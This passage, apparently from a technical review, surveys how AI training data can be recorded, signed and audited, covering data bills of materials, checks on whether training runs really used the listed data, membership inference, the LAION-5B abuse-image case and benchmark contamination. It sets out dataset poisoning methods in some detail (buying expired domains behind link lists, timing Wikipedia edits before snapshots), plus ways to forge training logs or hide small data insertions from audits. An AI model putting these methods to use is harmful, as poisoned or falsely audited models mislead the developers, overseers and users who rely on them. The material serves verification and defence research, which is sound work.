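TAIBOM, a framework from the University of Oxford and the company NquiringMinds, links the stages when different organisations carry them out. In *TAIBOM*, Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues define a signed record for each dataset, with its hash, location, licence and time of access. Another record groups the datasets for one training run, and others cover the training code, settings, weights and deployed system. Each record points back to the ones it depends on. If one company collects the data, a second trains the model and a hospital runs it, the second company checks the first one's signatures and hashes before training, then signs a record that refers to them. The hospital can follow the signed records back to the original datasets without access to either company's computers.

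Safronov and colleagues compare TAIBOM's features favourably with those of SPDX, CycloneDX and model cards, but they report no trial on a large corpus. They list detecting data poisoning among its uses, but it would detect only changes made after the collector signed a file and would miss poison already in it. They come close to acknowledging this when they caution that "trusted" doesn't mean "secure" and that the scheme assumes trustworthy data providers. They have no procedure yet for recalling signatures when a dataset turns out to be bad.

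Signing petabytes of data seems easier than they expect. They suggest signing a sample, but a developer that uses a Merkle tree signs only the root. The developer must still hash all the data, which 100 processor cores, each handling a gigabyte per second, could do in about three hours per petabyte. Sampling would save part of that time but could miss small attacks. If the signed hashes cover a random 1% of documents and an attacker alters 100 documents, there is a 37% chance that the sample includes none of them.

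All these tools apply after somebody has collected the data, while C2PA, an industry standard for signing media, applies at the source. A camera, an editing program or a publisher attaches signed metadata, known as content credentials, that records a file's origin and edits. For a photograph, the developer could then rely on the publisher's signed statement of the source instead of the crawler's record. C2PA probably does much less for text, because few web pages carry credentials and extraction discards everything except the prose, so the developer would have to keep the original file to show the signature. An ordinary secure web connection can't prove the source to others either. It lets the crawler verify that it has reached the clinic's server, but both ends share the keys that protect the page in transit, so whoever runs the crawler could have forged any recording of the exchange.

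The fullest official advice is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It recommends signing the original data with algorithms that should withstand quantum computers, and having anyone who revises the data sign the revision. It also advises organisations to keep the data's history in an append-only signed ledger, sign each dataset when they take it in, and check the database's certificate whenever they start a training run. If the check fails, it advises them to abandon the run and audit the database. The agencies also recommend content credentials but note that these don't establish whether content is true.

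They also want suppliers of datasets and models to certify that their systems are free from "known compromised data". A supplier could honestly certify this without having searched very hard for compromised data.

### Two attacks on web-scale datasets

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski et al., 2023) describes two ways for an outsider to get malicious content into widely used datasets, only one of which a hash stops.

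Split-view poisoning exploits datasets that consist of a list of links. LAION-400M, for instance, was a list of about 400 million image addresses with captions, and users had to download the images themselves. Some domains expired after the list was compiled, so anyone could buy one and serve different images at the old addresses. In 2022, researchers looked up every domain in ten such datasets and checked which expired ones were for sale.

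| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |

At 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images, for $60 a year. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought control of about 0.1% of it for under $1,000.

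To find out whether anyone still downloaded these lists, the researchers bought six expired domains per dataset and logged the requests. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though they served only "not found" messages. In a local simulation, they replaced 1,000 images in LAION-400M (0.00025% of the dataset) and trained a model on the result. The model misclassified a chosen image 60% of the time. They looked for signs of real attacks and found none.

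Hashes stop this attack if the list's makers record a hash of each image when they first collect it and every user checks the downloaded image against that hash. Both conditions often failed. One LAION release included hashes of each image's web address and caption, but not of the image itself. PubFig and FaceScrub, two older collections of faces, included image hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one verified them.

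The check also raises many false alarms. The researchers had the original CC-3M images from 2018 and downloaded the same addresses again in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Site owners had resized, cropped, re-encoded or otherwise changed the other 1.8 million. There was no sign of malice, but a user who discarded every mismatch would have lost 62% of the surviving images. Perceptual hashes, which stay the same when an image changes slightly, would save most of these. But an attacker can design a poisoned image to match the perceptual hash of the original, so these hashes provide little security.

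After the researchers contacted the datasets' maintainers, six datasets, including CC-3M and LAION-400M, added SHA-256 hashes of the images. The researchers also added an optional check to img2dataset, the tool used for about three quarters of the downloads. But three large datasets appeared between the original warning and the paper's May 2024 revision, and none included hashes.

Frontrunning, the other attack, targets collections that somebody copies on a schedule. Wikipedia's volunteers usually remove vandalism quickly, but developers train on snapshots of the site, and a snapshot keeps whatever was on the page at that moment. The English edition's snapshots began on the 1st and 20th of each month, and several programs worked through the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed. An attacker could therefore estimate when the process would reach a particular article:

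expected time = start of this snapshot + (time of the article's last copy − start of the last snapshot)

The estimate of when an article would be copied was usually within about half an hour. About a third of reversions took more than an hour, so a well-timed edit had a reasonable chance of surviving until the copy. Carlini and colleagues made no edits, but they calculated from the public edit history that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles with one attempt at each. In other languages, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Wikipedia would surely have blocked anyone who tried this on millions of articles, but an attacker interested in a few dozen would have needed far fewer edits.

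A hash would not reveal the malicious edit, because Wikipedia would compute it after the edit was made. Every developer who downloaded the snapshot would find that it matched, even after volunteers had corrected the live article. Carlini and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia copy articles in random order over 24 hours, which they estimate would protect 89.5% of them. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply the corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem, but the paper reports no change to the procedure, and in May 2025 the NSA still described the snapshots as happening "at known times".

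Language models built on Common Crawl face an attack closer to frontrunning than to split-view poisoning. Common Crawl stores the text of the pages, so every developer gets the same copy, and a hash from Common Crawl would be enough to protect that copy from then on. But a hash can't protect against malicious text that a site served on the day of the crawl. An attacker who owns the site doesn't need good timing, because no moderator will remove the text. The NSA makes the same point about crawled data in general: there is no trusted original that anyone could have attached a hash to. It suggests trusting only material that appears on many different websites, and advises organisations that can't vet crawled data to avoid it for now.

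### Whose word the reader is taking

A signed and logged root therefore gives very different support to the five claims that people want a data bill of materials to establish.

| Claim | What the root adds | Whose word the reader relies on |
|---|---|---|
| The list is complete | The developer can't revise the list unnoticed | The developer's |
| The files match the list | Anyone with the files can check | Nobody's, if the hash function is sound |
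| The files came from the stated sources | The developer named these sources by a certain date | The crawler's, or the publisher's if it signed the file |
| The developer trained on these files and nothing else | The list existed by a certain date | The developer's |
| The contents are harmless | Nothing | That of whoever inspected them |

Readers can sometimes rely on a third party instead of the developer. If Common Crawl signed its archives, a reader could check a listed page against them without having to trust the developer about what the crawler had fetched. Common Crawl has much less reason to lie about this than a company facing a lawsuit over its training data.

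The root binds the trainer only to the dataset that went into the tree. A company could build the tree from one corpus and train on another, and only evidence about the training run itself could expose the switch. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which proposes a way to value training data, overstates the guarantee when it says the root binds the trainer "to the exact dataset used". Elsewhere it more carefully describes its scheme as establishing the integrity of records and not the correctness of the training. A valid signature also doesn't show that a corpus is harmless. Attackers have distributed malicious software under valid signatures, and a signature on a poisoned corpus would be just as valid.

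A signature makes lying riskier for the developer, even when the reader has only the developer's word. If a former employee leaks a file from the training cluster that isn't on the list, the developer may dispute that the file is genuine, but it will struggle to claim that someone else wrote the list or that it had published a different one at the time.

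## Showing that the model was trained on the listed data

To show that a developer trained on the corpus whose root it signed, somebody has to check the training run itself. A model starts as a large set of random numbers, called weights. At each step, the training program takes a batch of text and adjusts the weights so that the model predicts that text slightly better. A large run has tens of thousands of steps, and nobody can read the batches back out of the finished weights. A full check therefore has to cover the starting weights, every step, and whether the last step produced the released model.

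### Fixing the order of the text in advance

Training programs usually mix and shuffle documents as they run, so the exact sequence can depend on how many machines the developer uses. According to *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection avoided this uncertainty by compiling the whole pretraining mixture for its Beam model beforehand into fixed sequences of about 16,000 tokens, in the order the model would see them. The training program only had to read them from beginning to end. The job that ran before training checked the links to source documents, the share of each source, the token counts and the quality of the shuffling. If useful new data arrives during a run, Reflection keeps the part the model has already seen and recompiles the rest.

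This requires little beyond storage. At four bytes per token, Beam's 23.8 trillion tokens would fill about 95 terabytes. It also works at commercial scale, since Beam has 501.3 billion parameters. Reflection can presumably look up which documents Beam saw at any given step.

But an outsider has to take Reflection's word for all of this, because the company compiled the sequence, checked it and ran the training. The frozen sequence does give an independent checker something definite to test, unlike a list of datasets with approximate proportions.

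A small project can keep a similar record using hashes. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which trained a set of language models on Polish text from before 1918, recorded the hashes of each run's data files, tokenizer and training script, along with the random seed and settings. The program also printed the hash of each checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) when saving it. A developer that publishes such hashes during the run can't easily invent a different history later.

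### Re-running parts of the run

A checker who has the checkpoints can repeat some of the training. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, have the developer hand over the data in order, the code and settings, and the checkpoints. The checker loads one checkpoint, trains on the data listed for the next segment, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Small hardware differences mean that the two never match exactly, so the checker calculates a relative error:

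error = distance between the re-run and reported weights ÷ average distance the weights moved in the two versions of the segment

The segment passes if the error is below a chosen threshold. The checker doesn't have to trust the developer about the segments it re-runs, but it needs suitable hardware and access to confidential data and weights. Re-running every segment would take as much compute as the original training.

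Choi and colleagues therefore add a cheaper test to find suspicious segments. It relies on the fact that a model briefly memorises what it has just read. They measure this as

memorisation of a document = average loss on held-out text − loss on the document

where loss is the model's prediction error, and the held-out text is text that the developer set aside and didn't train on. For documents in a given segment, memorisation jumps at the checkpoint just after that segment and then slowly fades. If the developer made up a checkpoint or used different data, the jump is missing.

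The same jump gives an upper limit on how much of the listed data the developer skipped. Suppose 10% of held-out documents fall below a certain level. Skipped documents should behave like held-out ones, so about 10% of them should fall below it too. If 4% of the listed documents do, the developer skipped at most about 40% of the list. In a training run of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, this estimate consistently distinguished an honest segment from one in which the developer had skipped as little as 5% of the data. The checker needed to look at only 1% of the documents.

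The memorisation test can't detect added data, because the checker doesn't know which extra documents to look for. Choi and colleagues added either 50% more web text or 5% more computer code (about 25 million tokens) to a single segment of about 490 million tokens. The memorisation scores looked normal, but the weights had moved suspiciously far, and re-running the segment exposed the addition. Choi and colleagues accept that their tests would miss modest additions to a few segments and can't yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors. A developer could also hide extra data by skipping some of the listed data, which would make the movement of the weights look normal.

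The new tests use about 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not counting re-runs. The researchers tried the memorisation test on GPT-2 and on published models of up to 1 billion parameters.

Keeping every checkpoint can take a lot of storage. *SciCheck* (2026), a system for scientific projects, has the researcher use a single Merkle root to commit to all the checkpoints from one pass over the data, then keep only the segments that the checker selects.

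### Replaying steps exactly

The tolerance in these re-runs makes cheating possible. *OPEN-1B*, from the company Gensyn, describes a run that needs no tolerance. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the last digits of the sum. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Different chips add long lists of numbers in different orders, and the differences build up over many steps.

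Gensyn wrote a library that fixes the order of every sum and the rules for rounding. Gensyn also made the order of the documents depend only on the corpus and a random seed, not on the number of GPUs. Anyone can download the data, the code and the checkpoints saved every 100 steps, then replay part of the training run on an NVIDIA GPU, a CPU or an Apple computer. The result should match the published one bit for bit.

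The model has 1.61 billion parameters and trained on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps. A typical step took 28 seconds on 48 H100 GPUs, so one H100 would need at least 22 minutes to repeat it. Repeating the whole run would take about 3.7 GPU-years. Gensyn therefore hopes that many volunteers will each check a few steps, and each would have to trust the others about the rest.

This probably wouldn't work for the largest models. Judging by active parameters and tokens, Beam's pretraining took almost 900 times as much computation as OPEN-1B's, so a complete replay would take roughly 3,000 GPU-years. Beam's weights alone would also fill about a terabyte of memory at 16-bit precision, far more than a volunteer's computer has.

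In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) have the developer's own machines replay training steps. For every step, their software records a hash of the batch and compact fingerprints of the weights before and after, and adds them to a signed chain. It then replays about 1% of the steps, chosen at random. An outsider can check the resulting certificate on a single processor core. In tests on models of up to 2.02 billion parameters, the largest run took at most 19% longer than normal and used at most 11% more memory.

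The software computes the fingerprint by multiplying the weights by a fixed set of vectors and hashing the results. Swapping in different weights between steps should therefore break the chain. Liu and Sharma also tried to train a 100-million-parameter model to behave differently while keeping its fingerprint, and the software detected every attempt they report.

The weak point is the software that signs the chain, because it runs on the developer's computers. The researchers scrambled its code to make it difficult to extract the code or forge the software's behaviour, and they assume that the developer can't do either. A company with skilled engineers and a strong motive could spend months trying. Cryptographic proofs could replace the scrambled program, but they would be slower.

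### Letting the platform or the chip vouch for the run

A third party could run the training itself instead of checking the developer's computation. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, built a platform that trains the model and writes its AI bill of materials. The developer uploads a dataset, a starting model and settings, but can't run any code on the platform's machines. The platform trains the model in an isolated container and hashes the inputs and outputs. It then signs an in-toto attestation and a CycloneDX record, which anyone can check with the platform's public key.

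Producing the record took less than 0.4 seconds on average, however long the training lasted. But the platform handles only certain TensorFlow jobs on tables and images, and the longest timed job took under four minutes. Hashing a large corpus would take longer, but still very little time compared with training on it. It would be harder to get a leading AI company to run its model on somebody else's platform with no custom code. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest a government consumer-protection agency could back such a service.

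The buyer has to trust the platform's operator instead of the developer. The platform doesn't check the data's content, so a poisoned dataset in a valid format will pass. It also can't determine what went into the starting model.

Other projects use secure hardware to reduce how much people have to trust the operator. A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor that can sign a statement about which program it is running, with a key that the chip's maker can vouch for. According to Vandendriessche and colleagues, Atlas uses Intel's version to log training steps in a public ledger, and Laminator uses such hardware to issue signed "property cards" about a model's training and behavior. AICert uses a security chip to link the training settings and dataset hashes to the final weights, and supports fine-tuning in a fixed software container.

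The checker then has to trust the chip's maker and the design of the isolated environment. Researchers have found ways to extract secrets from Intel's environments, so this trust can be misplaced. The signed statement identifies the program that ran, but the hardware would sign it even if that program also read an undeclared dataset, so someone still has to read the code.

### Proving each step with cryptography

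A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that it did a computation correctly without revealing the private inputs. In principle this suits model training, because the developer could keep its corpus secret and the checker wouldn't have to trust anyone. But producing the proof takes a lot of computation, because the developer has to turn every multiplication in training into equations that a proof system can handle.

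*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reduces the work by leaving most of the model unchanged. The developer trains only adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, and proceeds as follows:

1. It publishes a hash of the starting model, a Merkle root of the dataset and the training rules.
2. It draws a batch and proves that every example in it belongs to the dataset.
3. It proves that it computed the update to the adapters correctly, and links the new weights to the old ones with a hash.
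4. It combines the proofs for all the steps into one.

Each step took 16.8 seconds to prove with small adapters and 31.2 seconds with larger ones. At 16.8 seconds per step, 10,000 steps would take about 47 hours. The final proof was about 4 megabytes, and a laptop could check it in less than 0.2 seconds. Because the proof system works with whole numbers and approximate formulas, the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose by 2–3%. The paper doesn't name the model or give its size, so it is hard to tell how well these results would apply to other models.

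The proof also starts from a finished model, so it provides no evidence about the pretraining corpus. Proving a full training run is much harder. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters, and models are now tens of thousands of times larger.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids this overhead by proving a single evaluation of the finished model instead of every training step. It works on models with about 100 times as many parameters as those handled by the largest earlier system in its comparison. But an evaluation only establishes how the final weights perform on some text, and two models trained on different corpora could pass the same evaluation.

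| Method | Whom the checker has to trust | Largest model shown |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen sequence, *Beam Model Technical Report* | The developer | 501.3 billion parameters |
| Re-running segments, Choi and colleagues | Nobody, for the segments it re-runs | 124 million (1 billion for the memorisation test) |
| Exact replay, *OPEN-1B* | Other volunteers, for steps it doesn't replay | 1.61 billion |
| Signed log with 1% replay, Liu and Sharma | The scrambled signing program | 2.02 billion |
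| Training platform, Vandendriessche and colleagues | The platform's operator | Small TensorFlow models |
| Proof of every step, *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Nobody, if the cryptography is sound | Adapters on an unnamed model |

Beam is about 250 times larger than the next largest model in the table with a stated size. Nobody in this literature has independently verified a training run anywhere near the scale of a leading commercial model.

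### "And nothing else"

Showing that a developer used the listed data is much easier than showing that it used nothing else. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust that would supply training data, points out that a developer could train a model on data it had scraped itself before training it on the trust's data. The developer could cheat in this way even if it carried out every later step honestly.

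To prevent this, Choi and colleagues calculate the starting weights from a random seed, and the seed from a hash of the dataset. The checker can recompute both. The developer might instead join the end of one run to the beginning of another. The weights would then jump at the join, and the model would show no memory of the earlier data. Inserting artificial checkpoints to smooth out the jump doesn't help, because those checkpoints fail the memorisation test.

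A developer could also hide a small amount of data in a few steps. Replaying a random 1% of steps has the same weakness here as hashing a random 1% of documents. The chance of catching the developer is

1 − 0.99ᵏ

where k is the number of steps with undeclared data. That is 99% for 460 steps but only 1% for a single step. One step in the main phase of OPEN-1B's training held about 4.7 million tokens, enough for some 3,800 average web pages, while *OPEN-1B* notes that a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of additions large enough for poisoning, but they spread the extra data evenly over the run. Concentrating it in one step might make the poison less effective, though a developer could do so near the end, when the model has little time to forget it. Only a check of every step would reliably catch this.

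In 2022, Thudi and colleagues raised a more basic objection in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. Each training update depends on an average over the documents in the batch, and many different batches have nearly the same average. A developer that trained on a newspaper's article and wants to deny it can forge the log by finding a batch without the article that would have changed the weights almost identically, and logging that batch instead. If the difference is smaller than the checker's tolerance, the false log will pass. Choi and colleagues report that other researchers have forged logs for small neural networks, and according to *SciCheck*, later attacks on this kind of log took fewer resources than honest training.

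Choi and colleagues respond by taking away the developer's freedom to choose batches. The seed depends on the list of data, and it sets both the starting weights and the order of the documents. Removing one article from the list changes the seed and reshuffles the whole corpus, and the new order won't match the pattern of memorisation in the checkpoints. They argue informally, without proof, that finding a second dataset that fits would be impractical. The method also requires the developer to have each large portion of the data ready before training on it.

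Exact replay probably makes forging much harder too, because a nearly identical update no longer passes. OPEN-1B stores its weights at 16-bit precision, so rounding could hide a very small difference. But Gensyn also hashes the optimizer's running averages at 32-bit precision, where the difference is more likely to show. Forging seems most plausible for a single document, whose effect on a batch is small. A developer probably couldn't use it to hide a billion tokens in a language that appears nowhere else in the corpus.

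Even a perfect check of pretraining wouldn't cover the training that follows it. Reflection trained Beam on another 950 billion tokens after pretraining, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model generated more than 100 million attempts at tasks and learned from the results. Choi and colleagues exclude reinforcement learning from their protocol because nobody knows the data in advance. So even if a developer truthfully says it pretrained a model on "these files and nothing else", the assistant people use may still have been trained on other data.

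### What an outsider can check alone

All these methods require the developer's help, but the developer doesn't have to publish its corpus. Liu and Sharma distinguish three cases. If the developer opens up the whole training process, a checker can test its claims about which texts it used and which it left out. If it publishes only the weights and a certificate, outsiders can still check that particular texts, such as benchmark questions, were not in the training data. If it offers the model only through an online service, the certificate can't establish that a text was used or that it was left out, and customers can't even confirm that the answers come from the certified weights.

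An outsider without a certificate must rely on membership inference, which means guessing from a model's outputs whether a text was in its training data. The simplest version measures how well the model predicts the text, since models tend to do better on text they were trained on. But they also do better on clichés, legal boilerplate and famous quotations, whether or not that particular copy was in the training data. Better versions compare the model's score with the scores of other models trained without the text.

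Membership inference gives only a weak signal for large language models. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes et al., 2025) tested one of the strongest known attacks on models of up to 1 billion parameters. In realistic conditions its AUC stayed below 0.7, so given one text from the training data and one from outside it, the attack would pick out the training text less than 70% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The researchers had also trained many comparison models, which a newspaper investigating a commercial model couldn't afford to do.

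This is consistent with the success of Choi and colleagues' memorisation test, because their checker has the checkpoint from just after training on the text and can average over thousands of documents. An outsider has only the final model, in which memorisation of the text has faded, and usually wants to check a particular document.

False alarms are a bigger problem than misses. Suppose, with invented figures, that a test wrongly flags 5% of articles that weren't in the training data. A newspaper that tests 10,000 articles will get about 500 hits even if the developer used none of them. To interpret its result, the newspaper must measure this model's false alarm rate on similar articles that were certainly not in its training data. Articles published after training ended are the obvious choice, but they cover different events, so the test may only be detecting the change in subject. Zhang,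 Das, Kamath and Tramèr made this argument in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove That a Model Was Trained on Your Data* (2024). *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* also concludes from earlier work that such tests cannot reliably confirm or refute that a developer used a given record.

A publisher who plans ahead can get stronger evidence by generating 1,000 random strings, putting one on its website and keeping the other 999 secret. A later model that wasn't trained on the published string would have a one in 1,000 chance of assigning it a higher probability than all the others. The publisher needs access to the model's probabilities. The string also has to get through filtering, and training on it has to raise its probability measurably, which may not happen if the string appears only once. The method can't help with articles that are already online. For those, the best evidence is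 a model that reproduces a long and distinctive passage word for word, though the developer may have got the passage from another site that copied it.

Both kinds of evidence can show that a list is false, if the passage or string appears in none of the sources the developer declared. But a model may not reproduce an article it was trained on, so neither kind can confirm that a list is true.

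## Tracing and withdrawing data known to be bad

A data record that no outsider can fully verify is still useful to people who want it to be accurate. A developer that has just learned of a bad source usually wants an accurate record. The source may contain illegal images, private files or planted text, or it may carry the wrong licence. The developer, and anyone who has built on its work, needs to know which models were trained on it. Customers use software bills of materials to answer a similar question about software, and answering it is probably the best use of a data record.

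Suppose a security team learns that somebody hijacked a clinic's website for a weekend and posted false dosing advice. Tracing it takes four steps:

1. Identify the item. The team needs the addresses of the altered pages, the dates, and preferably a copy of the text, because other sites may have reposted it.
2. Match it against the records. The team searches for the addresses and hashes, including those of copies that deduplication discarded. If it has access to the corpus, it searches for the text too.
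3. List the descendants. These include filtered subsets, translations, the models that trained on any of them, and other people's fine-tuned versions of those models.
4. Choose a remedy. The developer can filter the data for future runs, retrain the model, restrict what a hosted model will do, or withdraw it.

The third step, finding the models trained on a bad dataset, is awkward because each record lists the datasets behind a single model, so someone has to gather many records and search them together. A developer can do this for its own models, but it would work badly across Hugging Face, since most of the models Erfan and colleagues examined had no dataset listed.

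### How Stanford found abuse images in LAION-5B

The best-documented case involves images. In 2022 the non-profit LAION used Common Crawl to compile LAION-5B, a list of about 5.8 billion image addresses with captions. Developers trained Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, on parts of it. In December 2023 David Thiel, chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) that the list included many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.)

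Thiel explained the method in an interview, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023). An outside party had noticed suspicious entries but couldn't get anyone to act. Thiel's team started with the images that LAION's classifier had rated most likely to be explicit. It sent their URLs to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches an image and compares its perceptual hash with those of known abuse images. The team passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which could lawfully look at them.

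PhotoDNA accepted about five addresses a second by default, so checking the whole list would have taken some 37 years. To choose better candidates, the team searched for images similar in theme to the confirmed ones, using embeddings (lists of numbers that represent an image's content). They also used a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, to look for abuse images that nobody had catalogued, and compared exact hashes in the dataset with a US database of known material.

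The researchers examined more than 32 million entries, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). That is about half of one percent of the list. They found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. About 30% of the addresses they tried no longer worked, but developers may have downloaded those images before then. Thiel guessed that the true total was two to five times what the team had found.

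The search was possible only because LAION had published its links. Thiel suspected that other image generators had the same problem, but nobody outside the companies could check. Publication alone had not exposed the images, though, even after the list had been public for more than a year. 404 Media found chats showing that LAION's leaders knew in 2021 that such images might get into the dataset. LAION's classifier didn't single them out either. Nearly all the images that LAION later matched had scored above 0.99 out of 1 for explicit content, but tens of millions of other entries had scored above 0.95.

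The team found the images by comparing the list with databases of known abuse material, much as a software customer compares an SBOM with a database of vulnerabilities. Thiel thought LAION could have removed every known image during the original crawl if it had consulted a child-safety organisation. No comparable database seems to exist for poisoned text, so a team tracing it would have much less information to work from.

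### What LAION removed

LAION took the dataset offline on 19 December 2023 and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. LAION (2024) complains that it heard about the findings from the press only a day before publication. Security researchers normally warn the maker of a faulty product before they publish.

LAION obtained 16.2 million hashes of known images and links from the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, and about 3,000 more from Thiel. It could match them against its own list because it had hashed every image in early 2023 to defend against the split-view poisoning that Carlini and colleagues had described. This let LAION remove the matches without opening any links.

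The search found 2,236 matches, including the 1,008 Stanford had confirmed. LAION calls this an upper bound and says it refutes estimates of many thousands. But it is an upper bound only for exact copies of images the organisations involved already knew about. It leaves out resized copies and unreported images, so Thiel's higher guess could still be right.

If LAION had removed only the 2,236 matched links, anyone could have found the links to abuse images by comparing the old and new public lists. Thiel had given up on simply trimming the links for this reason. LAION instead removed about 65 million entries at once, using a high explicitness score and suspicious keywords, so that only about one removed link in 29,000 was a match. People with old copies or subsets could then delete everything missing from the new list. A stricter version left out 176 million entries. LAION also removed 399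 links that Human Rights Watch had reported as possibly revealing private information about children.

Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* describes how hard it is to clean an open dataset when no central body hosts the data. LAION could only urge people to clean the copies on their own computers.

### The models already trained

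Thiel told Hendrix that most of the harm came from the models, not the dataset. The main model was easy to find because Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* names the LAION subset used at each stage of training. Version 1.5 finished on a subset chosen for attractive pictures, but anyone who checked only that subset would have missed the earlier training data. Version 1.5 started from the weights of version 1.2, which started from those of version 1.1, which was trained on the full English-language part of the list.

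The card doesn't show whether the model trained on a particular image. At the stated batch size of 2,048, the 237,000 steps of the first stage would have covered about 485 million images, roughly a fifth of the English part. The English part contained hundreds of the matches, so the model almost certainly trained on some of them.

Leaving out all the abuse images might not have made the model safe. Thiel's report, quoted by 404 Media, says the model could combine the concepts of children and sexual activity, and that the abuse images probably had some influence too, though not necessarily a drastic one beyond that ability. The model could have learned each concept from legal pictures.

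Thiel wanted websites to stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safeguards, and told Fortune (2023) that legitimate platforms could stop offering them. Version 1.5 stayed on Hugging Face until the day before LAION's re-release, when the company Runway removed it as a "planned deprecation", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. People had downloaded it more than 6 million times in the previous month, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). The site Civitai still offered it and hundreds of models derived from it. A Civitai spokesperson said the company had no knowledge of the training data, although the model card named the data. Users have since uploaded copies to Hugging Face, including one named *Stable Diffusion v1.5* that its uploader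 calls an archival re-upload.

### Claims that a test is not in the corpus

When a search finds nothing, developers sometimes want to conclude that the item is absent. This happens most often with benchmarks, the standard tests of a model's abilities. If the training data included the questions, which researchers call contamination, a high score may partly reflect memory.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on six fully open models from a university in Abu Dhabi, describes a careful version of the usual check. The team looked for runs of eight consecutive tokens that a document shared with a test question, extended each match as far as it would go, and gave rare phrases more weight. It deleted every document that scored 0.85 or higher and logged each deletion. The team reports 88,625 deleted documents, with 197,149 matches. It scanned for 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 whose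 results it reports, so questions from the others may still be in the corpus.

The team acknowledges that this method won't find a paraphrased or translated question. For example, "Which planet in the solar system has the largest number of moons?" could appear on a web page as "Of all the worlds that orbit the Sun, which one has the most moons?" Both versions test the same fact but share no run of eight words, and a Japanese translation would share no words at all with the original.

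Developers now produce such variants in bulk. About three quarters of the tokens that the K2 team kept from NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC web collections are model-written rephrasings, translations or question-and-answer pairs based on web pages. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) describes a trillion-token corpus of text translated into 36 languages, which its publishers released without removing test questions. One English question could therefore appear in dozens of forms. Checking the original text before rewriting it is much easier than looking for every version afterwards.

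In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how much benchmark contamination the usual checks miss. They embedded all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pretraining data, and selected the texts closest to each test question. A language model then judged whether learning to solve the training example would be enough to solve the test question. They found at least one such match for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of a set of CodeForces competition problems. They then applied several developers' published filters to the matches. No single filter removed more than 6.5%, and all of them together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces matches and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

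Some matches with MBPP exercises are to be expected. One exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and any large collection of Python code will contain one. Such matches can still raise scores. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned three models on data that included reworded versions of half the questions in a reasoning test, with four versions of each question per 10,000 examples. On the other half of the test, these models scored 10 to 11 points higher than versions fine-tuned on clean data. For one of the three, part of the gap arose because the version fine-tuned on clean data got worse.

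Spiesberger and colleagues also found exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in Olmo 3's post-training data, despite the Olmo team's filtering. The team has since fixed the error. Outsiders could find it only because the data was public, and the researchers warn that treating Olmo as unusually contaminated would discourage other developers from publishing their data.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a better check for post-training data, which finds candidates through both matching text and similar embeddings, then uses a language model to identify which are real contamination. Checking a pretraining corpus this way takes more computation, but a large developer could do it. Spiesberger and colleagues needed two days on eight GPUs to embed 260 gigabytes. At that speed, the 21.6 terabytes of training data released with K2-Horizon would take at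 least 3.6 GPU-years to embed.

A searchable corpus lets people other than the developer look for bad data, including a test or a malicious page that nobody knew about when the developer filtered the corpus. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes an index that finds exact strings in internet-scale collections and retrieves the documents that contain them. A reader can then dismiss false matches and see how a test question got into the corpus. The test's writers may have taken it from the web, a quiz site may have copied it, or a blog may have quoted it as an example.

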